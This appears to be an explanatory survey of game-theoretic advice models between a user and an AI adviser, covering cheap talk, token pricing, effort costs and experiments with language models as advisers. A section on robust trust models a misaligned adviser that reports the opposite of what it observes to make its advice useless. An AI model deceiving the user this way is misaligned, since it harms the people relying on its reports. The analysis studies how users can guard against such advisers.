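# Costly communication in advice games between a user and an AI adviser

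## The advice game and what happens when talk is free

An advice game models a conversation before a decision. One player, the user, must choose an action. The other, the adviser, knows something relevant to the choice but cannot make it for her. They may exchange messages before she acts. The standard model dates from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), and economists have since used it to study officials who advise ministers and consultants who advise firms. The adviser can also be an AI system.

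The standard model assumes that messages are free, but conversation with an AI system usually is not. The user may pay by the token, the unit of text by which AI providers bill output, and she spends time writing questions and reading answers. Somebody also pays for the computing behind each reply. Whether she consults the adviser, and how much she learns if she does, depends on who bears these costs. This section starts with the free case because it shows how much information a conflict of interest destroys even when messages are free.

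### A user, an email and an adviser

Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, begin with a user who has to write an email in style A or style B, only one of which suits the occasion. Her payoff is 5 if she chooses the right style and -10 if she chooses the wrong one. Which style is right is the *state*, and her *prior*, or her belief about the state before any conversation, is even odds. She can work out the answer herself through careful thought, at an effort cost of 4, or ask an AI adviser at a cost of 1. The adviser's information is correct 90% of the time, and its reply, "A" or "B", is the *message*. The adviser's payoff is 1 if it names the right style and 0 otherwise.

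A *strategy* is a complete plan. The adviser's plan assigns a message to each thing it might know. The user's plan covers whether she asks and what she does after each possible reply. The two plans form an *equilibrium* when neither player could do better by changing only their own plan, and the user interprets each message correctly given the adviser's plan. In the email case, the adviser does best by reporting what it knows. The user then does best to ask, skip the careful thought and follow the reply. Her expected payoff is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 2.5.

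Without the adviser she would think the matter through, for a payoff of 5 − 4 = 1, since guessing gives her −2.5 on average. The *value of advice* is her expected payoff with the advice minus her expected payoff without it, before any cost of communication. Here it is 3.5 − 1 = 2.5, so she would consult the adviser at any communication cost up to 2.5. The advice has value because it saves her effort, even though it makes her less accurate. With the adviser she picks the wrong style one time in ten, whereas careful thought would always find the right one.

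### The formal game

For a single user, the game of Immorlica and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Nature draws a state ω from a distribution that both players know. Each player learns something about ω, and the adviser may learn things the user does not.
2. The user and the adviser take turns sending messages, the user first. She can end the exchange at any of her turns by sending nothing. The ordered list of messages is the transcript, τ, which is empty if she never asks.
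3. The user chooses an action a.
4. The user receives u(a, ω) − c(τ), and the adviser receives v(τ, ω).

The function c is the transcript cost. It is never negative, and it is zero for the empty transcript. It is otherwise unrestricted, so it can represent a price p per unit of text, a flat fee per question or the minutes the user spends reading. A cost to the adviser needs no separate term because the adviser's payoff v already depends on the transcript, so v can include a deduction of q per unit of text.

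The user can always stay silent at no cost, so in equilibrium her expected payoff is never lower than it would be without an adviser. She therefore starts a conversation only if the value of the advice covers the conversation's expected cost. This lower bound on her payoff holds for a user on her own, but Immorlica and colleagues show that when several people play against one another, access to an AI system can leave its owner worse off because the others adjust to it.

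Saying that an AI adviser "wants" something means only that its training makes it behave as though it were maximising some payoff, which is all the game-theoretic model has to assume.

### What the adviser cares about

The adviser's payoff v(τ, ω) does not depend on the user's action a. This is the main departure from the older theory, in which the payoff depends on both the state and the action. Immorlica and colleagues justify the change by pointing to what a deployed system can observe. A human consultant may hope that a project succeeds because success looks good on a résumé. In their account, an AI adviser sees only the conversation, so its preferences can only concern the conversation. It has no stake in the action and therefore no incentive to persuade, although it may still favour some kinds of transcript over others.

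The argument fits some systems better than others. Companies optimise sales assistants for purchases (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026, *Truthful AI Advisors*), and a purchase is an action of the user. Immorlica and colleagues also let v include the user's expected payoff, judged from the conversation alone. A system trained to maximise *predicted* purchases would likewise satisfy their definition and act much like an adviser who cares about the action. The two assumptions have different consequences when the user changes how she responds to messages, because this changes how an adviser who cares about the action ranks its messages, but not how one who cares about the transcript does.

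Results from one side therefore do not carry over automatically to the other. Crawford and Sobel's model assumes an adviser who cares about the action. So does Hertel and Smith's *Not so cheap talk* (2012), where sending messages lowers the adviser's payoff. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, where misreporting lowers it, makes the same assumption, as does the theory of delegation, in which the user hands over part of the decision. Findings about advisers rewarded for seeming helpful rest on the transcript assumption, as does the analysis of a provider whose income depends on the length of the output. Contract theory is closer to this second group, since its agents typically care about the effort their work takes and not about the outcome. But contracts involve paying the agent money, and Immorlica and colleagues assume that nobody can pay an AI adviser.

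### Free talk with a biased adviser

Economists call messages *cheap talk* when they are free, non-binding and impossible to verify. To see what cheap talk can achieve, suppose the right tone for the email is a point ω on a scale from 0 (casual) to 1 (formal). The adviser knows ω, but the user considers every point equally likely. If the user writes in tone a, she loses (a − ω)², so large misses are disproportionately bad. The adviser loses (a − ω − b)² because it always wants the email to be more formal than the user does, by an amount b called its *bias*. Both players know b, which is 0.2 in this example.

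The user cannot rely on the adviser to report the truth. If she believed every report, an adviser who knew that ω was 0.3 would report 0.5, and she would write the email it prefers. Subtracting 0.2 from every report would not help her, because the adviser would then add 0.4.

A vaguer report can survive. Let the adviser say only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at some cutoff t. The user's best response is the average of the states that remain possible, which is t/2 after "low" and (1 + t)/2 after "high". For the adviser to respect the cutoff, it must be indifferent between the two messages when the state is exactly t. Its ideal action there is t + b, and its loss is symmetric, so t + b must lie halfway between the user's two actions:

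t + b = ½ [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = t/2 + 1/4, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.2 the cutoff is 0.1, so "low" covers states from 0 to 0.1 and "high" covers states from 0.1 to 1. The user writes at 0.05 after "low" and at 0.55 after "high". When the state is exactly at the cutoff, the adviser would like 0.3, which is 0.25 from both. It prefers "low" at any lower state and "high" at any higher state, so it has no reason to misreport.

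A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains why the intervals are so unequal. If the cutoff were at one half, an adviser just below it would always claim "high". Widening the upper interval moves the user's response to "high" further from the cutoff, until the response is higher than even the biased adviser wants.

Within an interval of length ℓ, the user's average squared error is ℓ²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so her expected loss is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12 = 0.0608. She would lose nothing with full revelation, and with no advice she would write at 0.5 and lose 1/12, or 0.0833. The advice therefore reduces her loss by 0.0225, which is 27% of the reduction a fully truthful adviser would give her. Nine tenths of that reduction comes from the rare message "low", which moves her from 0.5 to 0.05, while "high" moves her only to 0.55.

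In every equilibrium, the adviser's expected loss is the user's expected loss plus b² (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4*, MIT lecture notes on cheap talk). When b = 0.2, the adviser's loss is 0.1008. It would be only 0.04 if the adviser could bind itself in advance to tell the truth. Economists call this ability *commitment*, and the adviser in a cheap-talk game lacks it.

### How fine the advice can be

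Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium of their model, the adviser reveals only which interval the state lies in. This is called a *partition equilibrium*. The theorem is correct, although Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and repaired it in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

In the uniform case, indifference at each cutoff makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.2 the step is 0.8, so two intervals fit into a total length of 1, but three do not, because their lengths would add up to more than 0 + 0.8 + 1.6. Jain and Roy (2026) state in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* that, in general, N intervals are possible only if b is below 1/(2N(N − 1)). The limit is 1/4 for two intervals, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four, so the adviser can convey nothing when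 b is 1/4 or more.

With N intervals and bias b, the user's loss is 1/(12N²) + (N² − 1)b²/3. If the bias falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the players still have only two intervals, but the cutoff rises to 0.3 and the loss drops to 0.0308. At b = 0.05, a third interval becomes possible and the loss is 0.0159. These examples fit Crawford and Sobel's general finding that the user does better as the players' preferences grow closer, provided they use the finest partition available.

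### Babbling, and why there are several equilibria

Cheap talk always has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which messages convey no information, even when b is zero and the two players agree completely. Suppose the user ignores whatever the adviser writes and sets the tone at 0.5. The adviser then has nothing to gain from any particular message, so it may as well send the same one in every state. That message carries no information about the state, so the user is right to ignore it. An unexpected message does not upset the equilibrium, because the user can respond to it with 0.5 as well.

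The guarantee requires that messages are free and that the adviser cares only about the action. If messages cost the adviser something, it is no longer indifferent between them, and an adviser whom nobody heeds will send the least costly one. In Immorlica and colleagues' example, a professor always writes the weak, effortless recommendation letter because the employer never acts on letters. If the adviser cares about the transcript, babbling may disappear altogether. In the A-or-B email case, the adviser earns its payoff of 1 for naming the right style whether or not the user listens. Once asked, it therefore reports what it knows, and a user who understands this has no reason to ignore it.

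Informative equilibria can coexist with babbling. At b = 0.2 there are two equilibrium outcomes, babbling and the 0.1/0.9 split. At b = 0.05 there are three, with one, two and three intervals. Free messages get their meaning only from how the players use them, and more than one convention can sustain itself.

Among the possible conventions, both players prefer the finest partition before the adviser learns the state, and Crawford and Sobel took this as a reason to focus on it. Once the adviser knows the state, it may prefer a different convention. If ω is 0.3, for example, the adviser's ideal action is 0.5, the action that babbling produces.

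Wolitzky describes another test, which Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed in 2008. It rejects an equilibrium if an adviser who knows that the state is 0 would gain from proving it. At b = 0.2, this adviser wants an action of 0.2, and proving the state would lead to an action of 0, which is 0.2 away. Babbling leads to an action of 0.5, which is 0.3 away, so the adviser would rather prove the state and babbling fails the test. The two-interval equilibrium passes because the adviser can say "low" and get an action of 0.05, which is only 0.15 away. The test supports selecting the finest equilibrium but doesn't prove that real players will reach it. Jain and Roy make the same selection and acknowledge that their results would not hold under babbling. Every figure for the value of advice under cheap talk likewise assumes that players reach the finest equilibrium.

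### More than one round

The benchmark allows a single message, while users and AI systems hold conversations. Krishna and Morgan showed in 2004 that extra rounds can help even though the user has no information to contribute, and Wolitzky works through their example for b = 0.1. The adviser first reveals whether the state is above 0.2. If it is, a random draw continues the conversation with probability 5/9, and the adviser then reveals whether the state is also above 0.4. With probability 4/9, the conversation ends and the user acts knowing only that the state is above 0.2. The risk of being cut off deters an adviser with a low state from claiming a high one. The user's loss is 0.0300, compared with 0.0308 for the best single message.

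At b = 0.2 a different construction also improves on the single message. Jain and Roy report from earlier work that if a neutral mediator received the adviser's report and made the recommendation, the user's lowest possible loss would be b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.0533 here. Direct conversation cannot reach that level for biases above 1/8. Free conversation of any length can therefore reduce the user's loss only from 0.0608, the single-message figure, to somewhere above 0.0533.

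It is also unclear how much of the improvement a chatbot's user could obtain. The players generate their random draw by each naming a number at the same time, so neither can control the sum. In Immorlica and colleagues' game, messages alternate, so whoever names a number second controls the result.

### Language models in the adviser's seat

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the adviser. Each model received the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and wrote one message. The positive biases ranged from 0.01 to 0.12. The researchers measured how much information about the state the messages carried, on a scale from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. The finest equilibrium would score between 0.18 and 0.53, depending on the bias. The models averaged between 0.82 and 0.96, excluding one that often broke the required format.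 They typically stated the true number plus their bias, which anyone who knows the bias can undo.

People also reveal more than the theory predicts in laboratory versions of the game, so this is not unique to machines. The experiment does not show that the models would stay candid under pressure. Its "user" was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages, and it automatically corrected for the exaggeration. With such a user, the equilibrium's vagueness would have left the adviser worse off than candour did, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out. When they told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, and the other four almost never did. The benchmark is therefore a better guide to what a biased adviser can credibly convey to a user who reacts strategically than to what current models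 do unprompted.

### Who can bear a cost

When communication is costly, the form of the cost matters as well as its size. For instance, limiting the adviser to one answer with two options doesn't change the outcome of the single-message benchmark at b = 0.2, where the adviser uses only two different messages anyway. The same limit on an unbiased adviser would raise the user's loss from 0 to 0.0208.

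| Form of cost | Who bears it | How it enters the game | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | User | c(τ) = p × length | The fee of 1 for a reply in Immorlica and colleagues |
| Price | Adviser | Its payoff falls by q × length | Messages ranked by their cost to the adviser in Hertel and Smith |
| Price per token | User, with the provider as recipient | c(τ) = p × tokens, and the provider's income rises with the same count | Metered access to a language model |
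| Effort | User, adviser or both | Part of c(τ) for the user, a deduction from the adviser's payoff | Reading a long answer, or making one clear |
| Penalty | Adviser | A deduction for reports that depart from the truth | *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* |
| Hard limit on length | Nobody pays, but the user loses whatever does not fit | Longer messages are unavailable | An adviser that may reveal one product feature out of two in Immorlica and colleagues |

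## When the user pays for each message

Charging the user is the simplest way to make conversation costly. The adviser's payoff does not depend on what she pays, so the charge gives the adviser no new reason to be honest or brief. It works by affecting whether she starts a conversation and when she ends it.

### When to ask and when to stop

Write U(μ) for the best expected payoff the user can get by acting at once when her belief about the state is μ. She starts from her prior, μ₀. A conversation produces a transcript τ and leaves her with a revised belief, μ_τ. She should consult the adviser if

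E[U(μ_τ)] − U(μ₀) ≥ E[c(τ)].

The left side is the value of advice and the right side is the expected transcript cost. Both are averages because the user decides before she knows what the adviser will write or how long the transcript will be.

Asking is worthwhile only if the expected value of the reply exceeds the cost of the message, and a reply has value only if some possible answer would change what the user does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) applies the same comparison in reverse, to a software agent deciding whether to question its user. A user who expects babbling, or uninformative replies, may as well read them when messages are free, but if messages cost anything, she never asks and the transcript is empty.

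Once a conversation is under way, she cannot recover what she has spent, so she looks only at what comes next. If the next message were the last one available, she would buy it whenever the expected improvement in U was at least its price p. This one-step test can stop her too early, because it ignores any messages after the next one. The full rule is

W(μ) = max{U(μ), E[W(μ′)] − p},

where W(μ) is the value of holding belief μ with the option to continue, and μ′ is her belief after one more message. She continues while the second term is larger. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) uses an equation of this kind for a language-model agent that can either keep generating text or pass its task upwards, and calls what the one-step test misses the "option value" of continuing.

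An original example shows the difference. Suppose the email writer has no time for careful thought and believes, with probability 0.8, that style A is right. She can buy replies one at a time, each correct 75% of the time and independent of the others given the true style. A single reply of "B" lowers her confidence in A only to 0.57, so she would still choose A, and the first reply has no value under the one-step test. A second "B" lowers it to 0.31, and she switches. Buying one reply, and a second only if the first is "B", raises her expected payoff by 0.94 and takes 1.35 replies on average, so it is worthwhile at any price up to about 0.69 per reply.

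A higher price makes the user stop sooner. *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) proves this for a system that buys answers from language models to sort items into two classes. Stopping is best once the system's belief favours either class strongly enough, and a higher price can only widen the range of beliefs for which stopping is best. Use of the adviser can drop abruptly as the price rises. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), a learning algorithm that paid a fee each time it consulted an expert did so in 96% of rounds at a fee of 0.17, 79% at 0.51, and fewer than 10% at 0.85.

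### What the email writer will pay

In the email example of Immorlica and colleagues, the adviser saves the user 4 in careful thought but has a one-in-ten chance of leaving her 15 worse off, an expected loss of 1.5. The price ceiling is therefore 2.5. Above that price, she would go back to thinking for herself, and would be more accurate but worse off than when the price was below the ceiling.

The most the user will pay for advice depends on how much effort careful thought takes her. If it takes less than 1.5 units, she will think carefully even after reading the adviser's reply, so the advice is worth nothing to her. Between 1.5 and 7.5 units, each extra unit of effort raises the most she will pay by one unit. Above 7.5 units, she would guess if she had no adviser, so the most she will pay stays at 6.

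### How long an answer is worth buying

The email adviser's reply has a fixed length. To show how a price affects length, the next calculation uses the earlier scale of tones from 0 to 1 and assumes that every state is equally likely, the loss is squared error, and the adviser is honest. It is an original illustration, not a published result.

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The user learns from the first bit which half of the scale contains the state, and from the second which quarter. After B bits, she has narrowed the state to an interval of length 2^−B. Her expected loss is then (1/12) × 4^−B, so each bit removes three quarters of the remaining loss. At a price of 0.01 per bit, her position is as follows.

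| Bits | Expected loss | Reduction from the last bit | Bill | Loss plus bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0833 | none | 0 | 0.0833 |
| 1 | 0.0208 | 0.0625 | 0.01 | 0.0308 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0156 | 0.02 | 0.0252 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0039 | 0.03 | 0.0313 |
| 8 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0.08 | 0.0800 |
| 9 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.0900 |

The user does best with a two-bit message, because the second bit is worth 0.0156, which is more than its price, and a third would be worth only 0.0039, which is less. The nth bit is worth 4^−(n+1), so she buys nothing at a price above 1/16. Below that, each time the price falls to a quarter, she buys one more bit.

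An honest adviser that ignores the user's bill always prefers to send more, because every extra bit brings her action closer to the state. No advice can be worth more than 0.0833 to her, which is her entire loss without it. A reply of nine bits or more costs at least 0.09, so she does not consult an adviser that sends one, however accurate it is. If the adviser sends eight bits, she consults it but gains only 0.0033, compared with 0.0581 from a two-bit reply. Their disagreement about length then removes nearly all of her benefit, even though they agree completely about the action.

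How much this hurts the user depends on when she can interrupt. In the game of Immorlica and colleagues, she can end the exchange only at her own turns. She leaves after two answers if the adviser answers one yes-or-no question per turn, but if its first reply is nine bits long, she must take all of it or none. Short turns therefore reduce the harm to her, provided that writing the extra questions takes little effort.

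The user will pay less for a message of the same length when the adviser is biased. With b = 0.2, the one-bit message "low" or "high" reduces her loss by 0.0225, compared with 0.0625 for an honest bit.

Charging the user for messages also weakens the case for the finest equilibrium, which Jain and Roy select when talk is free. At b = 0.05, the three-interval equilibrium reduces the user's loss by 0.0674 and the two-interval equilibrium reduces it by 0.0600. Distinguishing three messages takes at least 1.47 bits on average, while distinguishing two takes one bit. At a price of 0.02 per bit, the user's net gain is 0.0381 with three intervals and 0.0400 with two. The adviser, which pays nothing, still prefers the three-interval equilibrium before it learns the state.

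### Paying for an adviser that may be misaligned

In these examples the user knows what the adviser wants, but *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) studies a user who does not. The adviser is aligned with a known probability α and then reports truthfully; otherwise it may send any message. The user makes no assumption about how a misaligned adviser behaves, so she chooses the decision rule with the highest guaranteed payoff. The adviser's value is this guaranteed payoff minus what she could get alone. The paper puts no price on the advice, so this difference is also the most she would pay for it.

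In the email example, an aligned adviser is right 90% of the time. The worst misaligned adviser reports the opposite of what it observes, so it is right 10% of the time. Following the advice then guarantees the user an expected payoff of 12α − 8.5, and careful thought yields 1, so by this criterion she will pay at most 12α − 9.5. That limit is 2.5 when α is 1, as before, and 1.3 when α is 0.9. If α is below about 0.79, she would not follow the advice even if it were free. Paying the actual price of 1 is worthwhile only if α is at least 0.875.

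The worst-case assumption is deliberately pessimistic. If the user instead assumed that a misaligned adviser replied at random, she would still pay up to 1.9 when α is 0.9.

The alignment she needs also depends on the decision. Dworczak and Smolin define "minimal viable alignment" as the highest α at which a misaligned adviser can still make every message uninformative, and they prove that with N possible states it lies between 1/N and 1/2. Suppose there are ten equally likely states and the adviser knows the true one. To make each message uninformative, the misaligned adviser has to spread its false reports over the nine other states, and they can offset the truthful reports only if α is at most one tenth. With two states, all its false reports name the other state, and the threshold is one half.

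Passing this threshold guarantees valuable advice only if every improvement in her information is useful to her. The email writer needs 0.79 rather than 0.5 because careful thought is already a good alternative. A user with only two actions and no information of her own also tends to need more than one half. Her best rule is generally to trust every message or none. Her threshold is the larger of G and L, divided by G + L. Here G is the second action's average advantage over the first, counting zero when the adviser's information does not favour the second action, and L is its average shortfall, counting zero when the information does favour it. With G = 3 and L = 1, she needs α above 0.75.

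In richer decisions, the user can trust a report partially. Dworczak and Smolin show that the user's best rule is to accept reports inside a "trust region" and replace any report outside it with a point on the region's boundary. In their medical example, a doctor has her own evidence about whether a patient is sick, and an AI system reports a probability based on an image. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad and α is 0.9, she accepts probabilities between 0.24 and 0.76 and treats a report of 0.99 as if it were 0.76. When α is 0.75, the region shrinks to between 0.36 and 0.64. A doctor who paid by length would have no reason to buy the detail that distinguishes 0.8 from 0.99, so doubt reduces the length of the answer worth buying as well as its price.

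### Several advisers, or one chosen after a trial

A user who distrusts every adviser may still do well if the advisers are biased in different directions. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give the example of a doctor who can consult several AI systems, each favouring one drug company's products. No single system shares her aims, but the biases cancel out on average. The general condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' utility functions is within ε of the user's own, up to a constant. Each adviser commits to a rule for conducting conversations, and the user sees the rules and responds as well as she can.

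In one version of the game, the user tries out the advisers and then uses only the one that serves her best. In every equilibrium, her payoff is then at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her. If her payoff were lower, any adviser could switch to the rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would use, and she would choose that adviser. The switch would raise her utility by more than 2ε. It would therefore also raise the weighted average of the advisers' utilities, which tracks hers to within ε. At least one adviser would then gain from switching, which cannot happen in equilibrium. The same bound holds when she consults all the advisers before each decision, provided her behaviour depends on what she learns and not on which adviser taught her.

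The condition on the average is plausible in at least some settings. Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios and generated up to 100 imperfect copies of it by rewording its instructions. The best weighted combination of the copies matched the original judgments substantially better than the best single copy.

The model limits the number of rounds but includes no charge for conversation. If each conversation cost the same amount, consulting k advisers would cost k times as much as consulting one. A user who can spread the cost of a trial over many decisions would then pay less by choosing a single adviser after the trial.

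The guarantee can also fail when there is a charge, because no adviser's utility includes the user's bill. Suppose the bits example had several honest advisers, all committed to eight-bit replies. The user would choose an adviser that switched to two bits, but her action would then be less accurate. Each adviser's utility depends on her action whether or not she chooses that adviser, so none of them switches, and she still gains only 0.0033. Advisers that earned something from being chosen would have a reason to shorten their replies.

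### What people do when access takes effort

The consultation rule implies that fewer people will ask as asking becomes harder. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports a forecasting game with 69 participants that bears on this prediction. Participants made a first forecast about a city-management task and saw a recommendation labelled as coming from an "enterprise AI". In ten rounds, they could also get a second recommendation from a "personal AI" by typing a code before time ran out. The researchers had fixed all the recommendations in advance.

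Participants obtained the extra advice in 50.7% of rounds when the code had four characters, 43.5% when it had six and 39.9% when it had eight. With ten characters, the figure was 29.7% under a ten-second limit and 19.6% under an eight-second limit. Much of the drop at ten characters came from people who tried and failed. Participants also tried less often, attempting the code in about 42% of the ten-character rounds, compared with 53.6% of the four-character rounds.

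Participants all saw the codes in the same order, and the tasks changed along with the codes, so the decline may partly reflect fatigue or the particular tasks. The differences between people are clearer. Twenty participants never obtained the extra advice, and three obtained it in all ten rounds. If everyone had had the same chance of obtaining it in each of the two four-character rounds, about 34 of the 69 would have obtained it in exactly one of them, but only 12 did. This would be expected if people differ in how they weigh the value of a second opinion against the trouble of getting it.

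Uncertainty about whether a user will consult her personal AI also affects her other advisers. Liu and Sinchaisri model an adviser that wants the user's estimate to land on a target and can predict what her personal AI will tell her. Suppose the target and her initial estimate are both 100, the personal AI will say 120, and she weights all her sources equally. The adviser recommends 100 if she never consults the personal AI, and 80 if she always does, to cancel the AI's error. If she consults it half the time, the best compromise is to recommend 93.8, which makes her final estimate 96.9 when she does not consult it and 104.6 when she does.

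With these weights, the adviser's loss is greatest when the user asks 60% of the time. A charge that deters only some users can therefore distort the free advice that users receive. The result assumes that the user takes recommendations at face value, whereas the user in a cheap-talk game would recognize the adjustment.

### Advice that replaces the user's own thinking

The email writer gives up careful thought once she has an adviser. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a general rule for this choice. Let a correct decision earn γ and an incorrect one lose β, and let independent work cost λ in effort. A rational user accepts the AI system's answer when

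P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β),

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the system and the user, working alone, are right. Because effort is costly, she sometimes accepts advice that she knows to be less accurate than her own work. In the email example the rule gives 1 − 4/15, so she would accept free advice that was right only 73% of the time. A price of 1 for the reply offsets part of the effort it saves, and raises the required accuracy to 80%.

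A bonus for independent work should discourage people from taking advice, as a price on advice would. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people who classified distorted images under a time limit. Participants who received only a flat reward for correct answers accepted the AI system's suggestion 50.5% of the time. When the researchers moved half of the reward into a bonus for solving any image independently, acceptance fell to 13.0%, but accuracy also fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. A bonus limited to images on which the system had low confidence cut acceptance to 19.9% and raised accuracy to 65.3%.

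Some participants only appeared to work independently. Under the bonus for every image, participants chose to work independently and then submitted the system's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of these matches were probably genuine agreement, but several participants said they did it for the money. Everyone saw the suggestion before choosing, so the experiment measures whether people accept advice they already have, not whether they would pay to get it.

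Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, ask when free advice makes the final decision worse. In their model, the user receives the advice, chooses how much further to investigate at her own cost, and then acts. They judge the decision by its payoff before subtracting the cost of investigating, because other people often see the decision but not the effort behind it.

Chen and colleagues prove that with only two possible states, advice never lowers this measure. The email example also has two states, but accuracy falls by ten percentage points there because careful thought costs the writer 4 whatever she already believes. Chen and colleagues instead assume that an inquiry costs more the more uncertainty it removes, so the user can inquire just a little, and settling a question costs less when she is already 90% sure. If the email writer's thinking had this kind of cost, measured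 by Shannon entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty) and scaled so that completely settling a 50-50 question still cost 4, she would investigate until she was 93.1% sure, with or without the adviser's reply. The advice would save her effort and leave her accuracy unchanged.

The guarantee fails with three states. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient whose condition is low-risk with probability 0.3, unsuitable for treatment with probability 0.6 and severe with probability 0.1. Treatment is worth 1, −3 and 3 respectively, and withholding it is worth 0. On her own, the doctor spends 0.244 on diagnosis and makes decisions worth 0.364, for a net payoff of 0.120.

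Now an AI system tells her, without error, whether the case is severe. She treats the severe cases. She neither investigates nor treats the others, because finding the low-risk patients among them is no longer worth the effort. Her decisions are worth 0.300, 17.6% less than before, but she saves the effort of diagnosis and her net payoff rises by 0.180. Under the consultation rule, she would pay up to 0.180 for advice that makes her decisions worse. At any higher price, she would go back to investigating cases herself, and her decisions would improve.

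## The effort of explaining and of understanding

Unlike a price, the effort of writing or reading a message is usually invisible to the other player. The adviser can observe that the user received an answer but not how carefully she read it, and the user often cannot tell whether an explanation is hard to follow because the subject is difficult or because the adviser explained it carelessly.

### What the user tells the adviser

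Before an adviser can help, the user has to say what she wants. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) model this step in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*. The user has a task she could do herself, such as writing an abstract, and an AI system that will do it competently but not necessarily to her taste. The system aims to match her preference, so she has no strategic reason to hide anything and leaves things out only because describing her preference takes effort.

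The user's preference θ is a number, for instance how formal she likes her prose. Across the population, θ follows a normal distribution with variance S, which the system learned in training. If she says nothing, the system produces the population average, called the default. If she describes her preference, the system receives θ plus random noise, which shrinks as she puts in more effort. It then produces a weighted average of her description and the default. The weight on the default, w, is also the fraction of the system's initial uncertainty about θ, the variance S, that remains after her description.

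Castro and colleagues measure her effort by *mutual information*, the average amount by which one quantity (here her description) reduces uncertainty about another (her preference). In this model it equals −½ ln w. Halving the remaining variance always takes half a bit, so an exact description would take infinite effort. If D is the squared distance between her preference and the average, her expected loss is

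L(w) = w(1 − w)S + w²D − (λ/2) ln w.

The first term is noise from her description that ends up in the output. The second is the pull towards the average, and the two together make up the *fidelity error*. The last term is her effort, which costs λ per unit of information. Setting the derivative to zero gives 4(D − S)w² + 2Sw − λ = 0, and the relevant solution is

w = λ / (S + √(S² + 4λ(D − S))).

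She compares this with saying nothing, which costs her D, and with doing the task alone, which costs a fixed amount Γ. When λ is at least S, she says nothing if D is at most S/2 + λ/4.

The next figures apply these formulas with S = λ = 1 and Γ = 1.2.

| Distance from average taste | What the user does | Bits shared | Fidelity error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Accepts the default | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
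| 0.87 | Accepts the default | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | Describes her taste | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 2.00 | Describes her taste | 1.10 | 0.36 | 1.12 |
| 3.00 | Works alone | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |

About 61% of users are close enough to the average to share nothing and accept the default, while those more than about 2.45 away from it do the work themselves. The output departs furthest from a user's own taste when she is about 0.87 from the average, a moderate distance at which the default is just good enough to keep.

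### Why outputs converge, and where bias goes

Each user gets output that is, in expectation, closer to the average than her own taste is. If everybody uses the system, the variance of the outputs in this example is about 0.53, compared with 1 for the preferences. Castro and colleagues prove that outputs are always less varied than preferences in this case, and that the loss of variety grows with λ. This happens even though the system makes the best possible use of what each user says.

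Later systems may learn from these outputs, which makes unusual tastes even harder to communicate. If preferences lie within a bounded range, everybody uses the system and λ stays fixed, the outputs become identical after a finite number of generations. The option of working alone prevents this, because users with unusual tastes stop using the system and their work re-enters the training data. In simulations, adding fresh human work to the training data also helped, sustaining a variance of 0.57 when the work came from the most unusual 1% of people but only 0.05 when it came from the most typical 50%.

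The effort users choose to put into describing themselves also determines how much of a system's bias reaches their work. Suppose the default is 0.1 more formal than the average taste. The output of users who share nothing shifts by the full 0.1. A user whose taste is at −1 is further from the default, so she describes herself more carefully and her expected output moves from −0.50 to −0.53. A user at +1 is closer to the default, so she makes less effort and her expected output falls from 0.50 to 0.40. Both changes make the output less formal, which offsets part of the bias. If everyone uses the system, about 39% of a small bias ends up in the average output at these values.

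That share rises with λ, and approaches 100% when describing a preference and working alone both take a great deal of effort. Users' satisfaction is a poor guide to the problem, because a slight lean in either direction helps almost as many people as it hurts, so average losses barely change even though the average output moves. But when a system under-represents unusual tastes, the loss falls almost entirely on the people who have them.

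Castro and colleagues assume that the system uses a description's precision only to set how much weight the description gets. But in their model, only people with unusual tastes write precise descriptions. If the system also treated precision as evidence of unusual taste, it would pull those users' results less towards the average, and outputs would converge less.

### Context in place of words

A user needs to explain less to an AI adviser that already knows what most people want. The adviser can likewise give a shorter answer to a user who knows the background, but it may misjudge what she knows.

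*Endogenous Ambiguity and Rational Miscommunication* (Suzuki, 2023) illustrates this with the sentence "Ken has an MD". If Ken lives in the United States, a listener will assume he also speaks English. If he lives in Japan, the listener will assume he doesn't, because the speaker would have mentioned it if he did. A listener who doesn't know where Ken lives can't tell whether the speaker means that he speaks English.

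In Suzuki's model, the adviser and the user both want the user to choose the right action. The adviser knows the state and the context, but is unsure whether the user knows the context. Each message has a cost to the adviser, and some cost more because they take longer to write. Even the highest message cost is less than the adviser's gain from being understood, so perfect communication is always worth its cost.

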